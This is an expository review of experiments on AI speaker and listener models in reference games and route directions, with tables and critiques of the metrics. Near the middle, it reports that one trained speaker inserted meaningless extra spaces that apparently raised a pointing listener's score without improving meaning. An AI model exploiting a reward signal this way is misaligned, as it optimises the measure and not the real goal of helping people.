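The right-hand column covers only descriptions that identified the object. GPT-4o was the best of the models tested, but even in its successful descriptions, most of the words didn't help. Asking for brevity removed some useful words along with the useless ones. Asking the model to reason first restored the useful words and some of the useless ones.

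With the standard request, GPT-4o's descriptions succeeded 83% of the time when the target was the only object of its kind, but 48% of the time when there were others. The success rate of people's spoken descriptions fell only from 94% to 92%. People who could not find GPT-4o's target most often complained that several objects fitted the description. As in the example of the hat and the tree, the model described the target well enough but did not check whether the description also fitted other objects.

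People and models also differed when several short descriptions would work. Ma and colleagues drew pairs of shapes in which "smaller", "lighter", "left" and "square" each picked out the target. People often chose "left", and they were more likely to name a feature the more obvious it was. The open models in this test were much less affected by how obvious a feature was. All four words lead to the right shape, so a listener model could correct this only if it factored in the listener's effort, as the visual-search account of reference does.

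Replacing the human judges with a listener model would have distorted the results. The model that Ma and colleagues tried agreed with people, on average, 69% of the time about whether a description worked. For people's spoken descriptions, human listeners succeeded 92% of the time and the model 65%. At those rates they would agree on 62% of the descriptions by chance, and they actually agreed on 65%, so the model's results were almost no help in predicting whether a person would understand a description. The model did better relative to chance on GPT-4o's standard descriptions, with 62% agreement against an expected 48%.

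Wright and Suhr published a newer measurement in September 2026, using some of the same photographs and a smaller model, Molmo. People found Molmo's target 88% of the time when it was the only object of its kind and 63% of the time when it was not. These figures are not directly comparable with GPT-4o's because Wright and Suhr told listeners to guess when unsure. Both models date from 2024, so neither result is a good guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

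### Learning from the listener's choice

A speaker model can learn from people's mistakes if it finds out which object they chose. In *COGEN*, Gul and Artzi (2024) had a vision-language model play a reference game with people over four rounds. Each game used ten abstract shapes made from the same seven pieces, and many looked alike. They first trained the model on only 104 successful games between people. It received a reward of +1 when its partner chose correctly and −1 otherwise, and after each round they retrained it on all the data collected so far.

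The model also ranked its own descriptions by drawing ten and keeping the one from which it, acting as the listener, was most likely to choose the target. Gul and Artzi gave the base speaker's probability no weight, because multiplying it by the listener's score strongly favoured short descriptions. A comparison system also drew ten descriptions but kept the one with the highest probability under the base speaker. In the first round, before any learning from people, the system that ranked with the listener succeeded 52.0% of the time and the comparison system 48.5%. The gain was small, perhaps because the listener was weak. Without the speaker's probabilities, it picked the right shape from people's descriptions only 43% of the time.

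By the fourth round, the full system's success rate had risen to 78.1%, compared with about 61% for a system that learned from feedback but had neither the ranking nor the data from games in which the model was the listener. In those games, whenever the model picked the right object from a person's description, that description was added to the examples used to train it as a speaker. These human examples helped prevent language drift, and the full system's wording grew closer to people's over the four rounds.

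To check whether the improvement came from players getting used to the model, Gul and Artzi brought the original version back in the last round. It did only 2.6 points better than at the start. The same group of workers played throughout, so the experiment did not test whether the improved descriptions would work as well for newcomers.

A failed description contains more information than a score of −1. If a speaker means one ball and the listener picks another, the description probably fits the other ball better. Tang, Mao and Suhr (2024), in *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication*, built this idea into a reward. Their speaker and listener stood in different places in a simulated room containing three balls. Only the speaker could see which was the target, and "on the left" might mean different balls to each of them. When the listener chose wrongly, the reward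 was

S(u | chosen ball) − S(u | intended ball)

where S is the speaker's probability of saying u for that ball. Training therefore made the description more probable for the ball the listener had chosen and less probable for the intended one. A correct choice earned 1.

Tang and colleagues trained the model LLaVA-1.5 on listeners' responses to 200 of its descriptions. They then tested it with people in 195 other scenes.

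| Speaker | Success with people | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 before training | 59.7% | 61.1 |
| Rewarded for success only, human choices | 65.6% | 54.6 |
| Reward that uses wrong choices, machine choices | 66.7% | 19.8 |
| Reward that uses wrong choices, human choices | 69.2% | 15.6 |
| Trained on 200 human descriptions | 67.9% | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o | 66.3% | 78.9 |
| People | 91.3% | 15.8 |

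In a larger test of 1,375 scenes, training with the best of these rewards raised success from 58.9% to 69.3%. Among the speaker's descriptions that Tang and colleagues examined, the share that mentioned the listener's point of view rose from 3% to 21%.

The reward had no explicit term for length, but the descriptions shrank to a quarter of their original length. One possible reason is that each extra word lowers the probability of the whole sentence. The difference between two sentence probabilities can be large only if at least one of the probabilities is large, which favours short sentences.

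The speaker learned more from human choices than from machine choices. Part of the difference may be that Tang and colleagues collected three human choices for each description but only one machine choice. The machine listener was also poor. It was an untrained copy of LLaVA-1.5, and it chose the right ball from LLaVA-1.5's own descriptions less than half the time. Its choices still helped the speaker, which is encouraging for anyone who cannot afford human listeners.

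Machine listeners are less suitable than people for judging descriptions. In scenes with randomly placed balls, people chose correctly from 90% of human descriptions and 68% of GPT-4o's. Groma, a machine listener, chose correctly from 64% and 67%, respectively. Although Groma had played no part in training either speaker, it was more accurate with GPT-4o's descriptions than with people's.

### Learning from where the listener looks

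Eye movements can show which words in a description were useful to a listener, which the listener's final choice does not. Wright and Suhr used 16,982 recordings of people's gaze as they listened to a description of an object in a photograph. They paired each word with the last place the person looked before hearing the next one, after allowing 200 milliseconds for hearing. They then trained a copy of Molmo to predict the next gaze point from the photograph, the words so far and the earlier gaze points. On recordings not used in training, the predicted gaze ended on the right object 84% of the time, compared with 67% for an earlier gaze model.

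The speaker, another copy of Molmo, practised on this listener model. For each description, the listener's gaze started at a random point away from the target and moved as the words arrived. Wright and Suhr tried four rewards:

- **Final gaze:** every word earns 1 if the gaze ends on the target.
- **Any gaze:** every word earns 1 if the gaze lands on the target at any point.
- **First arrival:** every word up to the gaze's first arrival at the target earns 1, and later words earn nothing. The marker that ends the description also earns 1.
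- **Progress:** word t earns (dₜ₋₁ − dₜ)/d₀, where dₜ is the distance from the gaze to the target after that word and d₀ is the starting distance.

The total any-gaze reward grows with the length of a successful description, so 20 words earn 20 and five words earn five. Under the progress reward, the intermediate distances cancel out and the total is (d₀ − d_T)/d₀, where d_T is the final distance. This total can never exceed 1, so padding a description adds no reward. Wright and Suhr rescaled the rewards before using them and penalised the speaker for moving too far from the original Molmo. When they removed that penalty in one version, descriptions shrank to one or two tokens and worked less well.

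For comparison, Wright and Suhr trained other speakers with an ordinary copy of Molmo as the listener, which points at an object instead of predicting gaze. In the simplest version, the listener received the whole description, and the speaker got a reward only if the listener pointed at the target. In other versions, the listener pointed again after every word, which let Wright and Suhr apply the same rewards as before.

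The final test used 200 photographs from each of four collections. A synthetic voice read each description aloud, three people clicked on the object they thought it described, and the description succeeded if at least two were right. Wright and Suhr give the number of participants as 586 in one place and 633 in another. They also ran a larger test with a held-out machine listener, Qwen, which had to draw a box around the object. Drawing a box is a stricter requirement than clicking, which probably explains part of Qwen's lower scores.

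| Speaker | Success with people | Average length in words | Success with Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo before training | 75.2% | 15.4 | 45.7% |
| Gaze listener, any gaze | 80.0% | 9.5 | 51.8% |
| Gaze listener, final gaze | 77.7% | 11.0 | 54.3% |
| Gaze listener, progress | 75.5% | 4.0 | 51.4% |
| Gaze listener, first arrival | 73.3% | 4.2 | 54.2% |
| Pointing listener, success only | 86.0% | 18.1 | 61.9% |
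| Pointing listener, progress | 73.9% | 4.4 | 52.1% |
| People | 92.5% | 3.4 | 89.0% |

No single speaker achieved both 80.0% success and an average of 4.0 words. The any-gaze reward made descriptions somewhat more accurate and shorter. The progress reward cut their length by three quarters without changing the success rate. For a man in a photograph, Molmo originally wrote "Man in pink shirt with short brown hair, looking left." After training with the progress reward, it wrote "Man in pink shirt," while a person wrote "pink shirt".

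Rewarding only success produced the most accurate speaker but made it wordier. The choice of listener also affected length. With the any-gaze reward, descriptions averaged 9.5 words when the speaker trained on the gaze listener and 24.4 when it trained on the pointing listener.

Two of the speakers would have looked like improvements if only Qwen had judged them. The first-arrival speaker beat the original Molmo by more than 8 points with Qwen but did slightly worse than it with people. Its reward counted even a passing glance at the target as success, and the predicted gaze stayed on the target after first landing there in only 37% of cases. People had to settle on an object and click on it, which is harder than glancing at it.

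The speaker trained for progress on the pointing listener also beat Molmo by more than 6 points when Qwen was the listener, but did slightly worse than Molmo with people. More than half of its descriptions contained extra spaces, sometimes in the middle of a word. Wright and Suhr suspect that the spaces gave the pointing listener more chances to find the target without adding any meaning. The spaces also made the synthetic voice stumble, so people may have failed to hear some descriptions they would have understood in writing.

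### What brevity is worth

Whether a short description is better than an accurate one depends on what a mistake costs. People took an average of 5.1 seconds to find the object with the progress speaker, 7.0 with the any-gaze speaker and 8.8 with the success-only speaker. Suppose that every failure costs a further F seconds, to ask again or undo the mistake. The average cost of a description is then

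time to find the object + (failure rate × F)

The progress speaker fails 24.5% of the time and the success-only speaker 14.0%. If each failure adds F seconds, the progress speaker's shorter descriptions take less total time when F is below about 35, and the success-only speaker's more accurate ones take less when F is above that. The any-gaze speaker never has the lowest total of the three. Short descriptions may therefore suit someone asking for a cup from a crowded table, who can easily try again, whereas a surgeon asking for an instrument may prefer the longer description.

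Penalizing length may be a simpler way to get short descriptions than predicting gaze. Wright and Suhr trained another speaker on the success-only reward with a small penalty for each token. The penalty halved the length of the descriptions, to 9.5 words, and lowered Qwen's success rate by less than a percentage point, to 61.1%. The any-gaze speaker's descriptions were about as long, but Qwen succeeded with only 51.8% of them.

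Training on human descriptions was more effective still. After training on about 88 descriptions, 1% of a set of 8,800, Molmo wrote 3.3 words on average and succeeded 60.3% of the time with Qwen. Further training on gaze lowered its success rate. Half of the test collections came from the same source as the human descriptions, which probably helped.

Nobody tested these alternatives on people, and Qwen had already misjudged two of the other speakers. Tang and colleagues did use people in their comparison, and found that training on human descriptions and training on listeners' choices gave similar results. The gains from gaze also depended on the speaker model. With Qwen as the judge, the progress reward made both of the other speaker models that Wright and Suhr tried less successful.

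### Gaze recordings in which nobody got lost

The gaze listener was trained only on recordings of people who heard a description written by another person and ended up looking at the right object. The training data therefore included no confused listeners, and no one listening to the long descriptions that Molmo writes. This could mislead the speaker. The listener model might fail to follow long descriptions that people understand, and so wrongly favor short ones. It might also identify the target from an ambiguous description that would leave people unsure.

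To examine the problem with long descriptions, Wright and Suhr tested the gaze model on 400 human descriptions and 400 from the untrained Molmo. It was more accurate on short descriptions from either source. They acknowledge that this affected the speakers, but argue that a listener model should do worse on descriptions that people find difficult, whereas the pointing listener can interpret things that mean nothing to most people, such as coordinates. One speaker trained on the pointing listener occasionally produced descriptions consisting only of coordinates.

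Two other listeners were trained to test whether short human descriptions were enough to make a speaker brief. One learned from the same recordings but predicted only the final gaze point. The other learned to point from the same human descriptions without any gaze data. Speakers trained with these listeners wrote more than 21 words on average, so exposure to short descriptions cannot fully explain brevity.

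However, both of those listeners make a single prediction from the whole description. The full gaze model makes a prediction at each word, based partly on its earlier predictions, so a long description gives it more chances to make errors. That weakness could still account for some of the brevity.

The concern about ambiguity has more support. One of the researchers checked 50 descriptions from each of several speakers and found that the progress speaker's had far fewer unnecessary words but were more often ambiguous. Its results with people were also weakest in photographs with several objects of the same kind, where ambiguity matters most. Success there was 62.8% before training, 64.3% with the progress reward and 65.8% with the any-gaze reward, compared with 74.7% for the success-only speaker and 84.8% for people's own descriptions.

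The success-only speaker's lead may be partly due to longer descriptions, so these figures do not prove that the listener model's lack of failure examples caused it. Recording people's gaze as they listen to Molmo's descriptions, including those that lead them to the wrong object, would provide such examples.

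## Experiments in which people follow written directions

Following directions takes a series of choices, whereas picking an object takes only one, and a single wrong turn can make every later sentence useless. If a walker follows each sentence correctly with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance of following five in a row correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The speaker also has more possible utterances to choose from, because it can mention any turn or landmark along the way in any amount of detail. A short list of candidates therefore covers only a small part of the possible directions.

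The results are also harder to score. A walker can follow nearly the whole route and stop in the wrong room, or go wrong at the start and find the goal by luck. People also compensate for bad directions. When a staircase mentioned in the directions isn't there, they look around, turn back and sometimes arrive anyway, so a test that records only arrivals gives the speaker some credit for the walker's persistence.

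### Small worlds with simple rules

In *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions*, Fried, Andreas and Klein (2017) extended reranking from single captions to sequences of instructions. They used four simulated worlds. SAIL is a grid of hallways with patterned walls and floors. In the other three, the follower mixes and drains beakers of coloured liquid (Alchemy), moves coloured figures (Scene), or removes shapes and puts them back (Tangrams).

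For each step, the base speaker proposed 20 sentences. The system ranked them by a weighted product of the base speaker's and listener model's probabilities, as Andreas and Klein's captioner did, and kept the top one before moving on to the next step. Each model was an ensemble of ten networks. In each world, three online workers tried to follow the directions for each of 50 action sequences.

| Directions | SAIL | Alchemy | Scene | Tangrams |
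|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base speaker | 62.8% | 29.3% | 31.3% | 60.0% |
| Reranked with the listener model | 75.2% | 75.3% | 69.3% | 88.0% |
| Written by people | 73.2% | 83.3% | 78.0% | 66.0% |

These are some of the largest gains that any listener model has produced in experiments with people, partly because small improvements at each step compound over a sequence. An Alchemy sequence has five steps. If the steps were independent, the success rates would correspond to 78% per step for the base speaker and 94% for the reranker, so a gain of 16 points per step would become 46 points over the whole task.

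The reranker was most useful for removing ambiguity. For one SAIL route, the base speaker generated an instruction to go forward four times, which was correct but didn't help someone unsure which way to face. The instruction the reranker chose added that the walker should reach the intersection with the bare concrete hall. In Tangrams, the base speaker sometimes generated instructions to put a shape back without specifying where. People writing directions made the same mistake, which may be why the reranker beat them by 22 points.

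A system with two sets of networks might do better simply because it has more networks. To check this, Fried and colleagues compared ten base speakers with a reranker that also had ten networks in total. The reranker still did better in all four worlds, by 11 to 44 points.

Ranking was easier in this set-up than it would be in a real building because the listener model received an exact description of the world, instead of having to recognise things in pictures, and judged only one sentence at a time. In one version of the SAIL test, the listener model correctly followed 68% of single human-written sentences but only 25% of whole routes. Its judgements might have been much less useful if it had ranked complete sets of directions.

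### Scores that miss whether people arrive

Fried and colleagues set the weight between the two models by maximising BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a text shares with a human-written reference. BLEU was a poor guide to how well people followed the directions. Reranking slightly lowered BLEU in both SAIL and Alchemy, but people's success rose by 12 points in the first and 46 in the second. Choosing the weight by people's success might have worked even better.

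Zhao, Anderson and colleagues (2021) studied this problem on a larger scale in *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions*. They used Matterport3D, a simulator that lets people move through panoramic photographs of real buildings, and Room-to-Room, a collection of routes through those buildings with human-written directions. Thirty-seven people made 11,886 attempts to follow directions, with three people trying each set. An attempt succeeded if it ended within three metres of the goal.

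Two of the speakers were neural networks that researchers already used to generate training data for direction-following programs. A third filled in templates using a list of the objects along the route. Zhao, Anderson and colleagues also damaged human-written directions in three ways to imitate common machine errors. After each walk, people rated the directions from 1 (too many mistakes to follow) to 5 (no mistakes). The table covers 340 routes in buildings that the networks had trained on.

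| Directions | People who reached the goal | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker-Follower network | 42.3% | 3.64 |
| EnvDrop network | 47.7% | 3.83 |
| Templates | 43.6% | 3.48 |
| Human-written, with rooms and objects swapped | 51.3% | 3.33 |
| Human-written, with direction words swapped | 58.9% | 3.67 |
| Human-written, with a phrase cut or repeated, or sentences reordered | 62.6% | 3.85 |
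| Human-written | 75.1% | 4.25 |

More people reached the goal with directions in which "left" and "right" had been scrambled than with directions from the better network. One likely reason is that the scrambled directions were longer, averaging more than 50 words compared with about 23 for the networks', so a walker who noticed a mistake had other clues to use. Length alone was not enough, since the template directions averaged 71 words and did no better than the networks'.

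People rated EnvDrop's directions above those with swapped rooms or swapped direction words but reached the goal less often with EnvDrop's, so the ratings would have misled a developer. Raters were asked about mistakes, and a vague sentence may contain none that a walker can spot.

Automatic scores did worse. Zhao, Anderson and colleagues measured them with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that a score puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. On about 2,200 machine-written directions, τ was close to zero for BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE and CIDEr, which all measure word overlap. Such measures can hardly detect the errors that matter most, because an error such as writing "right" instead of "left" changes only one word in twenty or more.

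Simulated followers did better. Zhao, Anderson and colleagues had three of them walk each route and averaged the results. The τ with people's success was between 0.21 and 0.27, which means the followers ordered roughly 62% of pairs correctly, ignoring ties. A model that judged how well the words matched the route, without simulating a walk, did about equally well. In the worked example from the theory of reranking, a listener model needed to order about 60% of pairs correctly to beat a default output that was 10 points better than the average of ten candidates. By that standard, reranking with these followers would barely beat the default. The comparison is loose because most of the pairs described different routes, and the measure of true success was noisy, with only three people per direction.

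The simulated followers could not reliably rank whole systems. Across the nine sets of directions, the 90% interval for τ between their results and people's success ran from −0.33 to 0.39. Zhao, Anderson and colleagues attribute this to the nine sets differing widely in style from the one collection of human-written directions the followers had learned from. A developer who used such a follower to choose between two speakers could easily pick the worse one.

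### Better candidates or better ranking

*A Cognitive Evaluation of Instruction Generation Agents* (Zhao, Nguyen and Daumé, 2022), the first version of their 2023 paper, compared search with ranking in the same photographed buildings. Zhao and colleagues trained three speakers on Room-to-Room. One was GPT-2, a small general-purpose language model with 124 million parameters. The other two were built for the task, one around an LSTM, an older network that processes a sequence one item at a time, and one around a transformer, the design behind current language models. 213 people followed directions for 75 routes, with one person per set of directions.

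The main measure was normalised dynamic time warping (NDTW), which scores how closely a walked path matches the intended one. It pairs up the points of the two paths in order, choosing the pairing with the smallest total distance D. In its usual form, for an intended route of n points and with distances in metres,

NDTW = 100 · exp(−D / 3n)

A perfect match scores 100. A walker who is always one metre from the matching point scores 72, and one who is always three metres away scores 37. A higher score doesn't always mean that the walker reached the goal. On a route of six points, a walker who follows the first five exactly but stops four metres from the sixth scores 80 and fails. A walker who strays five metres from each of the four middle points but then finds the goal succeeds with a score of 33.

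Zhao and colleagues first measured each speaker as it was, then gave it either human-level candidates or human-level ranking.

| Path score (NDTW) | GPT-2 | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speaker | 37.7 | 45.3 | 49.4 |
| With human-level candidates | 44.4 | 46.5 | 53.3 |
| With human-level ranking | 72.9 | 76.2 | 75.2 |

Better ranking raised the speakers' scores by 35.2, 30.9 and 25.8 points, compared with 6.7, 1.2 and 3.9 points for better candidates. Directions written by people scored 71.0. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the speakers search for candidates about as well as people do, and that nearly all of their weakness is in ranking them.

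The comparison is uneven because a better list helps only if the speaker picks the better items from it, and these speakers still used their own poor ranking. A speaker that chose at random from a list of only human-written directions would score about 71. These speakers scored between 44 and 53, so their lists presumably included machine-written directions too, and they usually chose those. If human-written directions always scored their average, the gains would correspond to the speakers choosing them for 20%, 5% and 18% of routes. The small gains from better candidates may therefore be another result of bad ranking, and they do not show how much a speaker would gain from better candidates if it could recognise them.

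The figures for human ranking could be wrong in the other direction. Zhao and colleagues define human ranking with a formula that selects, from the speaker's 11 candidates for a route, the one that a human listener is most likely to follow correctly. They do not describe how people made that choice. Three speakers with 11 candidates for each of 75 routes would produce up to 2,475 sets of directions. People followed only 1,200 in the whole study, including those from other conditions, which is too few to cover every candidate unless many were duplicates.

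The procedure matters because success on a single walk depends partly on luck. Suppose a route has four candidates, each of which gets a random person to the goal half the time. If one person tries each candidate and the researcher keeps one that worked, the apparent success rate is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. The next person to follow the chosen directions would still succeed only half the time. If Zhao and colleagues chose candidates by how well people had walked and then scored the same walks, some of the 26 to 35 points would come from this effect. The effect could also explain why machine-written candidates with human ranking scored higher than directions that people wrote. Ruling it out would require one group of people to choose the directions and another to follow them.

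Ranking was still a weakness of the speakers. Learned listener models picked better directions from the speakers' own lists than the ones the speakers had ranked first.

### One listener and ten

The learned listener models scored each candidate by how closely their simulated walks matched the intended path, so a candidate earned partial credit if the walks came close. An ensemble had ten listeners, each trained on a different random 90% of the data.

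| Listener model | GPT-2 | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 45.3 | 49.4 |
| One VLN-BERT | 38.9 | 39.8 | 46.2 |
| Ten EnvDrop-CLIP | 37.8 | 53.1 | 57.3 |
| Ten Recurrent VLN-BERT | 43.4 | 56.4 | 54.2 |

The single listener made two of the three speakers worse, by 5.5 and 3.2 points. The ensembles never lowered the score and raised it by as much as 11.1 points. This fits the result from reference games that ensembles are harder to fool, but the table does not isolate the effect of having ten listeners, because the single listener, VLN-BERT, is a different model from those in the ensembles. Zhao and colleagues did isolate that effect in a preliminary test, which compared one Recurrent VLN-BERT with ten for two of the speakers. The ensemble was significantly better for both.

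With only 75 routes, most of the gains in the table are uncertain. Only the LSTM speaker's gain of 11.1 points was statistically significant at the 5% level. The two gains of nearly 8 points with EnvDrop-CLIP were significant only at the 10% level. The routes also ran through buildings that the speakers and listeners had trained on. The networks that Zhao, Anderson and colleagues tested had success rates five to seven points lower in unfamiliar buildings.

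### Where the 11-point gain comes from

Zhao and colleagues summarise the result on the project's web page as an 11% increase in success rate at guiding real people. They published success rates for the original speakers and for the speakers with ten Recurrent VLN-BERT listeners.

| Speaker | Path score without and with listeners | Success without and with listeners | Ease of following, 1 to 4, without and with listeners |
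|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 37.7, 43.4 | 36.0%, 46.7% | 2.9, 3.0 |
| LSTM | 45.3, 56.4 | 49.3%, 54.7% | 3.3, 3.1 |
| Transformer | 49.4, 54.2 | 54.7%, 52.0% | 3.4, 3.2 |
| People | 71.0 | 76.0% | 3.6 |

GPT-2, the weakest speaker, was the only one whose success rate rose by about 11 points (10.7). The LSTM speaker's success rate rose by 5.4 points, which is 11% of its starting rate, and its path score rose by 11.1. Whichever comparison Zhao and colleagues had in mind, the best speaker did not gain 11 points. The transformer's success rate fell by 2.7 points, and the highest rate for any machine speaker in the table is 54.7% both with and without listeners.

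Only one person followed each set of directions, so a percentage point is less than one person. Out of 75 walks per speaker, eight more succeeded with GPT-2 and two fewer with the transformer. Over all three speakers, successes rose from 105 to 115 out of 225. A difference that small could easily be chance, so the study is much better evidence that listener models brought people closer to the intended path than that they got more people to the goal. People also found the directions from the two better speakers slightly harder to follow after reranking.

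Path scores improved more consistently than arrivals, as expected given that the listeners had ranked candidates by the similarity of whole paths. A developer who cares only about arrival could rank candidates by the simulated walker's final distance from the goal. That might help more people arrive, but the listener would have less information for distinguishing candidates.

In their slides, Zhao and colleagues also report closing 36% of the gap with people, measured by path scores. The transformer started 21.6 points below human-written directions, and EnvDrop-CLIP listeners raised its score by 7.9 points to 57.3, which leaves a gap of 13.7. The paper gives the remaining gap as 17.9 because it compares 57.3 with the 75.2 that the transformer reached with human ranking.

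### Listeners that learned only from human directions

Zhao and colleagues attribute the listeners' remaining errors to the distribution shift from human-written to machine-written directions. To measure the effect, they gave a person and a listener model the same directions and computed the path score between the two walks.

| Directions written by | VLN-BERT | EnvDrop-CLIP | Recurrent VLN-BERT |
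|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65.4 | 47.2 | 65.0 |
| GPT-2 | 43.1 | 31.6 | 39.9 |
| LSTM | 50.0 | 43.7 | 49.3 |
| Transformer | 52.1 | 41.5 | 51.9 |

Agreement fell for every listener. For Recurrent VLN-BERT, it dropped from 65.0 on human-written directions to between 39.9 and 51.9 on machine-written ones.

Some of this fall would occur even with a perfect listener model, because two people's paths will also agree less when directions are vague than when they are clear. The table fits this explanation, since agreement was usually lowest on GPT-2's directions, which people followed worst. But each set of directions had only one follower, so the effect of vague directions can't be separated from the listener model's errors. That would require a second person to follow each set, so that agreement between people could serve as a baseline.

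Agreement with people was also a weak guide to how well a listener ranks candidates. EnvDrop-CLIP agreed with people least on all four kinds of directions, yet using ten EnvDrop-CLIP listeners produced the highest path score of any learned combination, 57.3 with the transformer. A listener that often gets lost can still be useful if it gets lost more often on the worse candidates. However, EnvDrop-CLIP's lead over Recurrent VLN-BERT was only 3.1 points and may be due to chance.

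### Learning from where people went

One way to avoid the mismatch is to learn from people as they follow the machine's own directions. *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior* (Kojima, Suhr and Artzi, 2021) takes this approach in CerealBar, a game in which a leader and a follower collect matching cards in a simulated landscape. The leader sees the whole landscape, while the follower sees only what is ahead. The program played the leader. It planned the follower's moves and described them in words, without a listener model or reranking.

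After each instruction, the follower answered whether it had matched what they found and whether it was grammatical. Kojima and colleagues turned each attempt into training examples as follows:

- If either answer was no, the instruction became a bad example for the planned route.
- If both answers were yes, it became a good example for the route the person actually took.
- If the person had also done what the program intended, it became a good example for the planned route as well.

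The rule about the actual route gets some value out of failures, as Tang and colleagues later did when listeners picked the wrong ball.

Training on bad examples lowers their log probability, which has no lower limit, so a few bad sentences can dominate training. Kojima and colleagues therefore weighted each bad example by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the program wrote it. For example, a sentence that has become ten times less likely gets a tenth of its original weight.

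The program first learned from 360 games between people, then played about 100 games in each of 14 rounds, retraining after each round on everything collected so far. The share of instructions that people carried out as intended rose from 44.7% to 79.3%. For instructions to collect three cards, the share rose from 1.6% to 32.9%. The whole run took 27,031 instructions and cost $2,895.

Players might have improved with practice, so Kojima and colleagues secretly brought back the original program in the final round. It succeeded 45.1% of the time, almost the same rate as at the start. A version trained for as long as the final one, but only on the original data, reached 49.6%. In a separate comparison, learning from followers also gave a higher overall success rate than training on the same number of additional human-written instructions. One reason may be that human leaders plan differently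 from the program, so their instructions describe different kinds of routes.

As the program's instructions improved, they became shorter, used a smaller vocabulary and began to leave out landmarks that people needed. The share of instructions with errors fell from 68.5% to 26.8%, but among those with errors, the share that gave too little information rose from 8% to 26%. As a share of all instructions, this was a small rise, from about 5% to 7%. Kojima and colleagues suggest that followers may make up for missing details by exploring, in which case the program is rewarded for an instruction that worked only because the follower explored.

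Records from these experiments pair machine-written directions with the routes that people took, the kind of data that the listeners in the Room-to-Room experiments lacked. Training a listener model on such records would allow a direct test of how much distribution shift hurts performance.

### Marking the doubtful phrases

A speaker can also warn people which parts of its directions may be wrong. Zhao, Nguyen and Daumé (2024), in *Successfully Guiding Humans with Imperfect Instructions by Highlighting Potential Errors*, built a system that does this, HEAR, for the photographed buildings. In a sample of 40 sets of directions from their speaker, two thirds contained at least one error, and about a fifth of all phrases naming an object or a direction were wrong.

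HEAR compares each phrase with pictures of the intended route and highlights up to three that look wrong. Clicking on one opens a menu of three corrections, such as "turn left" for "turn right". The detector learned from human-written directions to which the researchers had added errors by changing rooms, objects and turns or inserting stray sentences. In *Hallucination Detection for Grounded Instruction Generation* (Zhao, Nguyen and Daumé, 2023), an earlier detector of this kind found errors better than the speaker's own word probabilities did.

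Eighty people took part, and each version of the system guided five people along each of 18 routes. Highlights raised the success rate by 6.7 percentage points and brought people 1.9 metres closer to the goal on average. Adding suggested corrections raised the success rate by another 2.2 points and brought people another 0.1 metres closer. The reported 13% increase appears to be relative, since the total gain of 8.9 points is 13% of a starting rate of about 68%. With 90 attempts per version, a difference of 8.9 points could be due to chance.

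People in the test could also press a "Check" button, as often as they liked, to find out whether they had reached the goal. Those who saw highlights and suggestions pressed it more. Zhao and colleagues think the hints encouraged people to keep trying, because a few marked phrases gave them specific alternatives to explore. A real walker would have no such button and might not know when to start looking for the mistake.

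The detector was far from perfect, and its errors sometimes did harm. In one case it flagged a correct phrase about a door on the right and suggested deleting it, and the user went another way. Success was 10 points higher when the researchers marked the errors and wrote the corrections themselves than when HEAR did. Highlighting could be combined with reranking, so that the listener model chooses the best directions on the list and the detector marks any parts that are still doubtful.

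### Newer speakers, older measures

The speakers in the 2023 study had at most 124 million parameters, very small by 2026 standards, so the study's split between search and ranking may not hold for current models. Better base speakers make different mistakes. *Less is More* (2021) describes one that builds its directions around landmarks. Only 16% of its directions were free of errors or weaknesses, but 63% of the faults were weak descriptions. Invented landmarks and wrong actions, both common in earlier models, made up 11% and 7% of the faults. People can often get past a weak description of a landmark, but a wrong turn is harder to recover from.

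General-purpose language models write fluent directions, but the directions are not reliably correct. In *LLM-Guided Indoor Navigation with Multimodal Map Understanding* (2025), a model wrote directions from maps of indoor spaces, and 49.5% of its responses were incorrect. About a sixth of the incorrect responses had only harmless faults, such as naming two shops in the wrong order, so roughly 42% of all responses had more serious errors.

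*Language-Conditioned World Modeling for Visual Navigation* (2026) reports a much better result, an average rating of 5.2 out of 6 for 640 machine-written directions that people had already checked. But the raters watched a video of the route and saw it on a map before judging the directions, so they could easily have approved ones that were accurate but ambiguous. The 2021 ratings came from people who had tried to follow the directions, and even their ratings put some of the systems in the wrong order.

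Word-overlap measures also remain in use. *Generating Vision-Language Navigation Instructions Incorporated Fine-Grained Alignment Annotations* (2025) scores its directions with BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE and CIDEr, although four years earlier these measures had shown no useful relation to people's success in following directions. It also tests whether the directions make good training data for simulated followers, a reasonable aim but a different one from guiding people.

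*GROKE* (2026) replaces the human walker with a language model that reads a street map as text and follows the directions. With one way of presenting the map, 62% of the model's errors came from failing to connect the words to places on the map or from miscounting landmarks such as traffic lights. A person in the street can usually count to the third light, so a speaker that ranked its candidates by this model's success would tend to avoid directions that involve counting, even when they are clear to people.

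## Tests of language models in the role of listener

The listener models in the navigation experiments learned from thousands of human-written directions and had trouble with directions in a different style. A large language model has learned from a much wider range of text, and a developer can make it act as a listener with just a prompt. The prompt includes what the listener would have, such as the utterance and the objects in view, but not what the speaker wants to convey.

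A developer can get a score from the model by asking for an interpretation and reading off the probability of each possible answer. If the prompt ends with "The speaker means object", the model assigns probabilities to "A", "B" and "C" as the next word, and the target's share is L(t | u). The developer can also have the model play a member of the audience and compare its reactions to different candidates. Role-play doesn't need the short list of possible interpretations that the first method requires, so it can handle a goal such as calming an angry customer.

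### Guessing a number from a clue

*On the Same Wavelength?* applies the first method to its game of clues and hidden numbers. The model receives the scale and the clue in the listener prompt and must answer with a value in steps of five, so there are 21 possible answers. The researchers read the probabilities directly from open models. For models available only through a company's interface, they drew 32 answers and counted them.

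They first compared the models with people as listeners, using 100 clues and 40 human guesses for each clue. The largest models were nearly as accurate as people, and the best model in each family typically correlated above 0.9 with the average human guess. But people's guesses varied more. People might place "early winter" anywhere from 60 to 80 on the scale from hot to cold, while the models tended to concentrate their probability on a few values.

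That narrowness can distort a ranking based on the probability of the exact target. Suppose the target is 75. Given clue A, the listener model assigns a probability of 0.9 to 80 and 0.1 to 75. Given clue B, it assigns 0.2 to 75 and 0.8 to 25. Clue B scores higher, although the model's guesses miss by an average of 40 points with B and only 4.5 with A. Scoring clues by the expected miss would avoid this problem.

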